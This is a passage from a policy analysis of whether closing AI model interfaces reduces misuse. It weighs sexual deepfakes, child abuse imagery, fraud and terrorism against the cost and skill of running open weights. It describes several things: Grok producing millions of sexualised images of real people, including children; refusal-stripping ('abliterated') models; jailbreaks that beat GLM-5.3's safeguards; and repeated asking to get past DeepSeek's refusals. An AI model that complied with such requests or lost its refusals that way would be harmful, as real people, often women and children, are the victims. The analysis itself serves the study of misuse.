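Closing an interface can prevent at most the harm done through it. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the total harm that is for any open-weight model. Researchers have instead asked people who misuse AI what they used, counted visits and downloads, and traced images to the models that produced them. The results suggest that most people who make sexual deepfakes use a website or app, though usually not one run by the model's developer. For fraud and cyberattacks, the evidence can't show which route is more common, because companies can record and report misuse of models they host, but not of models run on private computers.

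### How deepfake makers find their tools

The simplest approach is to ask people what they used. The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 2% said they had used technology to make fake nudes of someone else. Of these 24 people, who could give several answers, 71% had found their tools through social media, 53% had used search engines, and 25% had been sent a direct link. Most (70%) downloaded an app from their device's app store, while 30% didn't need to download anything.

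Young makers therefore seem to rely on ready-made products. But with only 24 respondents, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, even if those who confessed are typical of those who didn't. Self-hosting also remains possible, because although respondents mostly named image apps and ordinary photo editors, the list included a face-swap program that runs on the user's own computer.

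Survey estimates of how common the behaviour is vary widely. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 8% of 1,314 American teenagers said they had created AI-generated sexual content. The Jerusalem Post reported on a survey led by Chad Steel of George Mason University, in which 55.3% of 557 American teenagers had made at least one "nudified" image. Thorn asked only about nudes of other people, while Common Sense Media asked about any sexual content made with AI, including images that showed no real person. That difference could explain the gap between Thorn's 2% and Common Sense Media's 8%, but it hardly explains Steel's 55%. If Steel's figure is close to the truth, Thorn's survey identified only a small share of the teenagers who make these images, and the routes it recorded may not be typical.

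### Visits to "nudify" sites

Nudify tools turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 sites on the public web in March 2026 where users could upload photos of real people and get sexualised images or videos. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest had more than 9 million. In 2023, the research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 such services.

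The figure of 40.1 million visitors overstates how many people used these sites to make deepfakes. Someone who uses three sites may be counted three times, and many visitors presumably leave without making anything. The Institute also included face-swap, photo-editing and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, and some people visit those for harmless reasons.

Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites are counted. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten leading nudify sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025. The Institute's top ten had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. Growth is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since Indicator measured an increase of only 4% over the previous six months. The safest conclusion is that the sites receive at least several million visits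 a month, and probably tens of millions.

The Institute's traffic data appear to conflict with Thorn's survey because Thorn asked how people first learned about a tool, whereas the Institute counted every visit. In the Institute's data, social media supplied only 3.6% of visits to the top ten sites, while 52.5% came from people who went straight to the address and 25% from search engines. A person could discover a site through a YouTube video and type in its address on the next 20 visits, without needing to know what a model's weights are.

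Nudify sites are hosted services, but the model's developer rarely runs them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that their operators typically build on general-purpose open models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. An operator can serve millions of visitors after downloading the weights once, so these sites could keep running even if the models' developers closed their own web pages.

Operators of nudify sites depend on other companies. Lakatos reviewed 85 of these sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in service worked on 53. These companies could make a site harder to run or use, which the model's developer usually can't do.

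### Downloads and the people behind them

Some people who make deepfakes work directly with a model's weights. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for models adapted to depict particular people. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and separately examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified almost 35,000 deepfake models, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 they studied closely, 96% depicted women.

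Most of these models are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a larger model's output. Someone who downloads one still needs the larger model and a way to run it. The 15 million downloads accumulated over more than two years, averaging roughly half a million a month. That is far below the number of visitors to nudify sites, though downloads and visitors are not directly comparable.

A download count can be higher or lower than the number of people who use a model. It is too high when a hobbyist tries 30 models, or when automated software downloads the same files each time it starts on a new machine. Galactica's 701 downloads in a month of 2026 could have come from several hundred curious people or a few such programs. The count is too low when people share files privately or get them from a re-upload that has its own counter. It also doesn't measure how much a downloaded copy is used, since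 one download could produce a single image or supply a nudify site with 9 million visitors.

Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images, and Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. Some of the celebrity models surely produced nothing sexual, but the count also leaves out models that people share only in private groups.

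Tracing finished images avoids some of these problems. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 80,366 posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, both open models.

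If the detector is right, closed models made at most 42% of those images and 26% of the videos. These figures don't show how many makers hosted the model themselves, because an image from Stable Diffusion can come from a home computer or from a website that runs it. The analysis also left out images in which AI had altered only the clothing in a real photo, since detectors often mistake these for genuine photos. Nudify sites specialise in such images, so the results may under-represent them.

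Many people on the board didn't run a model themselves. They posted a photo and a request, and someone with the skill and equipment replied with a fake. The most prolific of these providers made 780 items, about 3% of the total. Unskilled people can therefore benefit from self-hosting without a website or app, and a few self-hosters can cause a lot of harm. Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research on other sites.

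Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that skilled and unskilled users gather in different places. They analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan thread devoted to making these images and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from between June and November 2025. The 4chan users exchanged models, instructions and 156 LoRAs of female celebrities, while the Reddit users shared links to 54 commercial nudify apps. The model mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

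The two groups are connected. In 56.3% of the cases where a newcomer became a maker, Medeiros and colleagues linked the change to "educators", experienced users who write guides and answer questions. But the researchers chose communities that were already interested in such images, so the balance between the two groups can't be assumed to hold among all makers. Someone who uses a nudify app once and never discusses it would appear in neither dataset.

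### When the developer's own service allows it

A developer's interface can become a major route if it permits the misuse. Grok, xAI's chatbot, edited photos for users of the social network X until xAI restricted the feature in January 2026. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used it to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 a day on the 4chan board. The difference is striking, even though "sexualised" is a broader category than the explicit images on the board, and the board is only one of many sites that carry such images.

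Grok was more convenient than most nudify sites because the photo, the tool and the audience were all on one platform. A user could ask for the edit in a reply to a woman's own post. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the start of April 2026 in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance.

How much of this harm comes through the interface depends heavily on what the developer allows there. If the developer's page already blocks sexual images of real people, withdrawing it may prevent little of this misuse, even if the developer's weights power dozens of nudify sites. A page that allows such images may be producing more of them than all the enthusiasts running their own copies of the model.

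### Child sexual abuse imagery

Offenders who make AI-generated sexual images of children use both routes, but specialists describe offline tools as especially important. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, warns in *Harm without limits* (2026) that LoRAs can run entirely offline and be shared privately, which makes them very hard to detect. In December 2025, its analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

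The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that analysts confirmed 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Several open-source video models came out in 2025, and the analysts saw offenders adopt them immediately. The analysts describe many of the makers as skilled people with powerful hardware who use methods that can take months to master. However, the Foundation doesn't record which tool made each item, and it notes that the totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

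People also misuse models through hosted services. The analysts found "companion" sites that offered sexual chats with simulated child characters and also generated criminal images. Members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The Foundation also reports that nudify bots and apps can now make sexual videos from a single photo.

Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received in 2025 about users who tried to generate abuse imagery with prompts or uploaded photos. Comparing this figure with the 8,029 images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed that year doesn't show that hosted services are the main route. The American figure counts reports of attempts, many of which may have failed, while the British one counts finished items that analysts found.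 The American figure would also miss people who run models themselves, however many there were, because online services can report users' attempts but offline programs can't.

### Fraud, cyberattacks and terrorism

Much of the public evidence about the use of AI for fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks comes from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. These reports show that criminals and state-backed groups use hosted services even though the provider can see what they do. Investigators may occasionally find that a suspect used an open-weight model. But the reports draw mainly on the companies' own user accounts and logs, so no one can use them to estimate how many criminals never opened an account.

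The same is true of the most serious cases. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) opens by reporting that people had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, in ways that could support biological weapons work. The case is a reason not to treat dangerous misuse as a problem of open weights alone. It also came to light with a model whose developer can monitor its use, which no developer can do with a downloaded copy.

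Evidence about criminals who run their own models is largely anecdotal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report from NPR, describes a cybercrime forum where one member wanted AI help with scam calls and another recommended a program that strips refusals from open-weight models. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. These people had at least heard of the option, but their posts don't prove that they used it. The report adds that popular hosted chatbots have helped people plan mass violence.

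According to the same report, Hugging Face now hosts about ten times as many abliterated models as in 2024, but this growth doesn't show who uses them. Security researchers, hobbyists and people who dislike refusals also download these models.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that his organisation has recorded more than 30 real terrorist plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance. They involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley doesn't divide the cases between hosted and self-hosted models. He notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier, so the record may also miss a recent shift between the two.

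Hadley expects open weights to appeal to terrorists because no company can monitor or withdraw a model on private hardware. He also accepts that terrorists have generally preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to get. For a lone attacker, a chatbot already on their phone may fit that description better than a model they have to install.

A misuser may not need to leave a hosted service to get harmful help. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with terrorism-related requests and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. Because 23 of the models were open-weight, this isn't an estimate for hosted chatbots, but Hadley reports that being open or closed was not the main difference between models that helped and models that refused. Two models whose makers had removed the refusals complied with 89% and 100% of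 requests. A misuser therefore has a reason to leave a hosted service only if it keeps refusing.

### Hosts of open-weight models

People can also misuse a model through third-party hosts. Hadley argues that these hosts should check customers who run models that don't refuse requests on a large scale. He would place similar duties on the sites that distribute the weights and the companies that supply the computers.

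These hosts matter more for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for an individual to run at home. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because the barrier disappears once someone with enough hardware offers the model to others. His main worry is a powerful model without refusals, hosted in a permissive country and open to anyone with an account.

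A third-party host would work much like a nudify site, with a skilled operator handling the weights and unskilled customers using a web page. The operator might keep logs but would have no reason to publish them. Misuse through such hosts can therefore be nearly as hard for outsiders to see as misuse on a private computer, even though an identifiable company might be able to stop it.

### Ordinary use

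Accidental harm depends on where ordinary people get their answers. Pew's figures imply that roughly 130 million American adults use chatbots, mostly hosted ones.

Self-hosters are much harder to count. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face together had 5 million downloads a month in early 2025, and the most popular version of Flux had over 1.2 million. Even if each download were by a different person, which is very unlikely, these audiences would be small compared with a leading chatbot's. Internet scans can also count self-hosted models by finding those on servers that their owners have left open to outside requests. The scans miss models on computers that don't accept such requests, which is how a careful misuser would run one.

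Download counts, scans and the model developer's logs miss the people who use an open-weight model inside an app. SlashData found that most developers who add AI features to their applications use open models, and those applications may have millions of users. For a model like Gemma, these users could far outnumber the people who ever typed a question into Google's own page.

### How records distort the picture

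Hosted misuse is recorded more often than misuse on people's own computers, so it can look dominant whether or not it is. Suppose 500 people misuse a model through its developer's website and another 500 misuse it on their own computers. If the developer catches a tenth of the people on its website, its threat report will describe 50 cases, all hosted. The report would be the same whether nobody or 5,000 people misused the model on their own computers.

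A developer that monitors its service well will also seem to have a worse misuse problem than one that doesn't monitor. When its detection improves, it records more cases even if misuse stays the same. Nudify sites, whose business is misuse, don't publish threat reports.

Other methods have different biases. Studies of technical forums over-represent people who run their own models, because those people gather there to exchange files and advice. Studies of posted images miss those that makers keep private, and 27% of the makers in Thorn's survey said they had never shared theirs. Traffic studies cover only the sites that researchers can find. Surveys can in principle cover every route, but reliable results require honest answers and far more than 24 makers.

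Police evidence could help show which route people take, since a seized computer may contain both downloaded models and a record of visits to hosted services. If investigators consistently recorded the tools in each case, researchers could compare the two routes within one group of offenders. The results would still overrepresent whichever route gets people caught more often.

### The interface's share for each kind of harm

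The evidence supports a rough range only for sexual deepfakes, and only for the share of makers who use a hosted service of any kind. That share is roughly 80% to nearly 100%. In Thorn's survey, app-store downloads and tools that needed no download accounted for nearly all the answers, although the list of tools included one that runs on the user's own computer. If one of the survey's 24 makers hosted their own model, the self-hosting share is about 4%, and sampling error alone could put the true figure as high as 20%. The estimate applies to young people and assumes that the apps process photos on a company's servers, as most probably do.

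| Kind of harm | Share through any hosted service | Share through the developer's own interface |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that mislead ordinary users | Nearly all for consumer chatbots | Nearly all for consumer chatbots; unknown for open-weight models inside other companies' apps |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people | Roughly 80% to nearly 100% of young makers | Probably small if the developer's page blocks them; possibly large if it allows them |
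| AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fraud, influence operations and cyberattacks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Help with terrorist attacks | Unknown | Unknown |

The range for sexual deepfakes is a share of makers, but s in the formula is a share of harm. A few prolific providers with their own copies of the model can produce far more images than the average app user, so the hosted share of the harm could be lower than 80%. The developer's own share is lower still where nudify sites do most of the hosting. In that case, closing the developer's page would prevent little of this harm, even though nearly all makers use a page hosted by someone.

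The share of accidental harm that comes through the public interface, s, may start near 1 for a new public demo and fall as other companies put the model into their own products. Withdrawing the interface early can therefore remove a larger share of that harm than withdrawing it late.

The available data don't justify even a rough range for the share of misuse that goes through hosted interfaces in child abuse imagery, fraud, influence operations, cyberattacks or terrorism. Offenders in all these areas have reasons to prefer private tools, but some use hosted services anyway. A developer can count the misuse it detects on its own interface, but it can't work out what share of all misuse this represents without an estimate of misuse elsewhere.

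## The cost and skill needed to run released weights

Closing an interface deters people only if the other ways of using the model are harder. For a small model like Gemma, they are only slightly harder. Running one of the largest models at home takes about €10,000 of equipment, but using it through another company's service can cost a few dollars a month or nothing.

### Hardware

The hardware a model needs depends mostly on its size, because the computer has to hold the weights in memory while the model runs. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so a billion weights need two gigabytes (GB). Users can shrink the files by rounding the weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Four-bit files are roughly a quarter to a third of the original size, but the rounding can make the model's answers worse.

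A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 GB of memory uncompressed, or 4 GB at four bits per weight, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Solaiman and colleagues noted in early 2025 that a version of DeepSeek-R1 of this size could run on a personal computer. Alpaca was slightly smaller, and the smallest Gemma needs about half a gigabyte. If a developer closes the web page for a model like these, almost everyone who wants to keep using it will have the hardware to run it.

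GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Cornelißen lists the sizes of the compressed versions that the company Unsloth published when the weights came out. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone, which gives these rough requirements:

| Version of GLM-5.3 | File size | Memory needed | Example of a machine that could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
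| Uncompressed, 16-bit | 1,508 GB | 1,810 GB | Two servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 processors |
| 8-bit | 801 GB | 961 GB | One server with eight H200 processors |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 560 GB | One server with eight Nvidia H100 processors |
| Smaller 4-bit | 365 GB | 438 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| 2-bit | 254 GB | 305 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB |
| Smallest | 217 GB | 260 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB |

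The Mac Studio costs just over €10,000. Cornelißen calculates that it could barely load the 467 GB version. With the 20% allowance, the 365 GB version seems more realistic. He expects the smallest version to be noticeably worse than the original. He considers GLM-5.3 practical for hosts and for companies with their own processor clusters, but not for a developer's desk. He thinks most teams will care more about GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights.

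Large models used to cost far more to run. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, needed at least eight H100 processors at about $25,000 each. That came to $200,000 before the cost of the servers, or $300,000 without compression. GLM-5.3 has nearly twice as many weights, but someone can now run a compressed copy for less than $20,000.

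That comparison exaggerates the fall in cost, because part of the saving comes from running a worse copy of the model. The $200,000 machine ran Llama at eight bits and could answer many people at once, while the Mac runs GLM-5.3 at four bits or fewer and answers one user slowly.

Models can also improve without needing better hardware. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, so it should need about the same memory, but its ExploitBench score is more than double GLM-5.2's. Anyone who bought a machine for GLM-5.2 in June could download GLM-5.3 in August and run a much better hacking model on the same machine. Hardware is therefore a barrier mainly at the first purchase, and a weaker one with each later release.

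### What a month of light use costs

Suppose a developer closes a free chat page that someone used for 20 requests a day. Each request contains 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, and each answer contains 500 tokens. Over 30 days, that makes 600,000 input tokens and 300,000 output tokens.

Solaiman and colleagues report that a third-party host charged $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 405B in early 2025. At those prices, a month's use of 0.6 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens would cost $7.80.

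Renting eight H100 processors costs $24 an hour, assuming $3 an hour for each, though rental prices vary widely. Renting them for an hour a day costs $720 a month, and renting them continuously costs $17,280. Buying them for $200,000 and using them for four years costs about $4,170 a month, not counting servers, electricity or repairs.

The same calculation for GLM-5.3 can use a recent price for GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices. That averages 46 cents per million tokens, or about 40 cents for the month. A chat user would probably pay more per token, because a long automated attack processes much of the same text repeatedly and hosts often charge less for repeated text. Even at ten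 times the rate, the month would cost about $4.

| Route | Llama 3.1 405B, early 2025 | GLM-5.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a host per token | $7.80 | Roughly $0.40 to $4, if hosts charge about what Z.ai charged for GLM-5.2 |
| Renting eight H100 processors for an hour a day | $720 | $720, for the 467 GB version |
| Buying a machine and using it for four years | $4,170 | About €210, for the 365 GB version |

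For light use, a third-party host is by far the easiest substitute for the closed page. In the Llama example, it costs about a ninetieth as much as renting and less than a five-hundredth as much as buying. The only setup it needs is an account. Some people will pay nothing, since Solaiman and colleagues note that most popular models have an interface that someone offers free for limited use.

Buying a machine becomes cheaper than paying a host only with heavy use. The Llama user would have to process about 480 million tokens a month, more than 500 times as many as in the example, to save money by buying. That volume is plausible for a spam operation but not for a prankster.

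Some misusers have other reasons to avoid a host, which may ask for a payment card, keep logs, filter requests or close the account. To avoid all of this, they have to run the model privately. That costs nothing extra if the model fits on their laptop, but hardware for a compressed GLM-5.3 costs about €10,000. Cornelißen argues that publishing GLM-5.3's weights lowered the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested, because anyone who could afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for hosted access.

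Price doesn't deter cyberattacks much either. AISI compared costs on tasks that an open model and a similarly capable closed model both solved every time. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The gap was wider for DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, which cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so an attacker's actual bill could differ.

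### Skill

Galactica's users in 2022 had to install a software package and write a few lines of code. Free programs such as Ollama now do most of this work. The user chooses a model by name, and the program downloads it and opens a chat.

AI agents can do much of the remaining setup work. An agent that controls a computer can check how much memory it has, pick a version of the model that fits, install the software and resolve errors that would once have made a beginner give up. Many developers ask for this help for legitimate reasons, so the company behind the agent has little reason to refuse. Agents can't add memory to a laptop, though, so the skill barrier has probably fallen faster than the hardware barrier.

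Removing a model's refusals has become easier too. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. This can be true only of fairly small models, because a $400 laptop can't hold a model as large as GLM-5.3.

Most people don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because they can download a version that someone else has already modified. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Abliteration is only one way of removing refusals, so these counts leave out models modified by other methods, but researchers at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found that it had become the most common method on the site. The number of different models is smaller than 6,000,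 because uploaders often publish the same one in several sizes.

A determined misuser needs only one good derivative, and platforms have removed few of these models. Tse and colleagues add that removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capability in larger models. The most worrying derivatives are therefore also the hardest to run at home, so whether any host offers them matters a great deal.

### Four tiers of actor

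Tse and colleagues divide actors into four tiers, which help show whom cost and skill requirements stop. The first two columns below follow their framework, and the other two apply the figures above to a developer that withdraws its public interface.

| Actor | What they can do with weights | If the page for a laptop-sized model closes | If the page for a model like GLM-5.3 closes |
|---|---|---|---|
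| Ordinary users | Run models with ready-made tools, without modifying them | They need a free program and some curiosity | They need a host |
| Skilled developers | Adapt models on one machine with public tools | Almost no barrier | They can use a host, rent a server or buy a machine for a compressed copy |
| Professional teams | Retrain a whole model and build agents around it | No barrier | They face a bill, but no technical obstacle |
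| Well-resourced actors | Match the developer's own expertise, data and computing | No barrier | No barrier |

An ordinary user who downloads a professional team's modified version of a model benefits from the team's skill but doesn't get its hardware. If the model is small, the user ends up almost as well equipped as the team, but a user of a very large model still depends on someone to host it.

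A misuser may not need a derivative if the original model is easy to manipulate. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*). In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. An ordinary user can do the same on any host that doesn't add its own filters.

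### How far open models trail closed ones

A person who switches to open weights is also limited to what those weights can do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyberattack capability.

The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so doing well on them doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

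Other evaluators found similar gaps. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index by the research group Epoch AI and placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Because the tests differ, these numbers don't show that the gap has widened since July.

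AISI's later results suggest that open-weight and closed models have both improved, while the gap between them has stayed roughly the same. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the open-weight Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest closed models. The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. Closed models had improved further by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run.

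A steady gap gives defenders time to prepare, but the harm someone can do with downloaded weights depends on the model's capabilities, which have grown quickly. In the formula, this raises the severity multiplier m for anyone who leaves a filtered service to run a powerful model without filters.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 and found that it could build complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview risky enough in April to limit it to trusted defenders.

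Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it helps defenders too. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Other results make GLM-5.3 look less capable. By Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported in August, it scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but was much worse at turning them into working attacks. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled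 tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Blanco also relays a reply from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. By 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, and Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but five weeks is a short time, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private server.

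These scores also don't necessarily apply to a copy run at home. Compressing GLM-5.3 to 217 GB makes it worse than the full version, and none of these evaluations measured how much hacking ability it loses. The gap between a closed model and what a person can run at home is therefore probably larger than four to seven months. Customers of a host that runs the full model avoid that loss, which is another reason hosts are the more important substitute.

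### Who still faces a real barrier

Cost and skill are still a serious obstacle for ordinary users who want a very large model that no company hosts. They can't run it on their own computers, and few would spend hundreds of dollars a month on rented servers or know how to set them up. If Z.ai had closed its service for GLM-5.3 and no other company had offered the model, most casual misusers would have lost access to it. This barrier lasts only until a company starts hosting the model, which is likely to happen sooner for a popular model than an obscure one.

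People who want both a powerful model and complete privacy face a smaller barrier. A lone offender may not have €10,000 for a machine and settle for a weaker model that runs on a laptop. A ransomware gang that expects to earn far more than that can treat the machine as an ordinary business expense.

People who want to keep using a small model after its public interface closes face almost no barrier. Closing Gemma's page in AI Studio could still prevent accidental harm, but it could do little to stop someone from misusing the model deliberately.

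## What users do after a hosted service closes

Running a small model at home is now easy, but people who lose a hosted service may not bother. In several cases, a company, a regulator or the police cut off easy access to a harmful tool while similar tools stayed available. Use of the closed service usually fell sharply and at once. Where researchers also tracked total harm, it either didn't fall or returned to its earlier level within about three months. Most users seem to have moved to another service that was just as easy to use, and there is little sign that people set up the tools themselves.

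### Grok's limits on image editing

Requests for Grok's public X account to edit photos surged on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted images of men and children, put the share at 65%.

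On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app or website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still generated images without a subscription after the first restriction. People who lost the feature on X could still turn to Grok's app, a nudify site or an open-weight image model.

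The number of sexualised images on X fell quickly. AI Forensics (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026) found that 53% of the images it sampled from Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%. The total number of images also fell, though Conger and colleagues don't say by how much. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of the images before the first limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users made no more images than before, the total fell by about 78%, and the number showing minimal clothing fell by more than 95%.

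The limits may not explain the whole drop. The share had fallen below 10% before X announced the second limit. AI Forensics suspects that X had already added some safeguards, but the craze may also have been fading two weeks after Musk's post. Users also had new reasons for caution, since Musk had warned on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and several governments had opened investigations. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 12 January.

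Some of the misuse continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of these, the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Many users asked for small changes, such as a sheer fabric or a costume copied from a second photo. In January, Conger and colleagues had similarly noticed that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

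The 3% is not directly comparable with the earlier 53%. AI Forensics counted any image of a person in minimal clothing, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where Grok fulfilled a request to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the limits and say they can't tell whether this kind of misuse rose or fell.

The 839 users still doing this produced the 1,526 confirmed cases, and the 170 who did it more than once accounted for 56% of them. The nine most active users accounted for 20%. A restriction that deterred casual users would leave a committed minority like this one, but the same minority may have accounted for just as large a share in December.

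None of these researchers followed the people who stopped. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from Grok's own service and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This content was far more explicit than what Grok had posted on X. Some of the people making it may have moved from X. If so, their images became more explicit but less public, because Grok no longer posted them underneath the victim's own photo. The severity multiplier, m, could therefore have been above or below 1.

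Nudify sites were another option. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of the 181 sites it studied appeared to be open to visitors from the UK on 1 April 2026, and only two of those verified that users were adults. The Institute's traffic figure is an average for December to March, so it can't show whether visits rose after X introduced its limits.

The surge in Grok's output is evidence that convenience matters. Open-weight image models and nudify sites were available throughout December, but Grok's output grew fourteenfold only after Musk drew attention to a free tool on a platform people already used. Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake forums, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more sexualised images of women than that in an average day. Most of the people who requested them had probably not been making such images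 elsewhere, so many probably didn't turn to other tools when X removed the feature.

### DeepNude, nudify sites and MrDeepfakes

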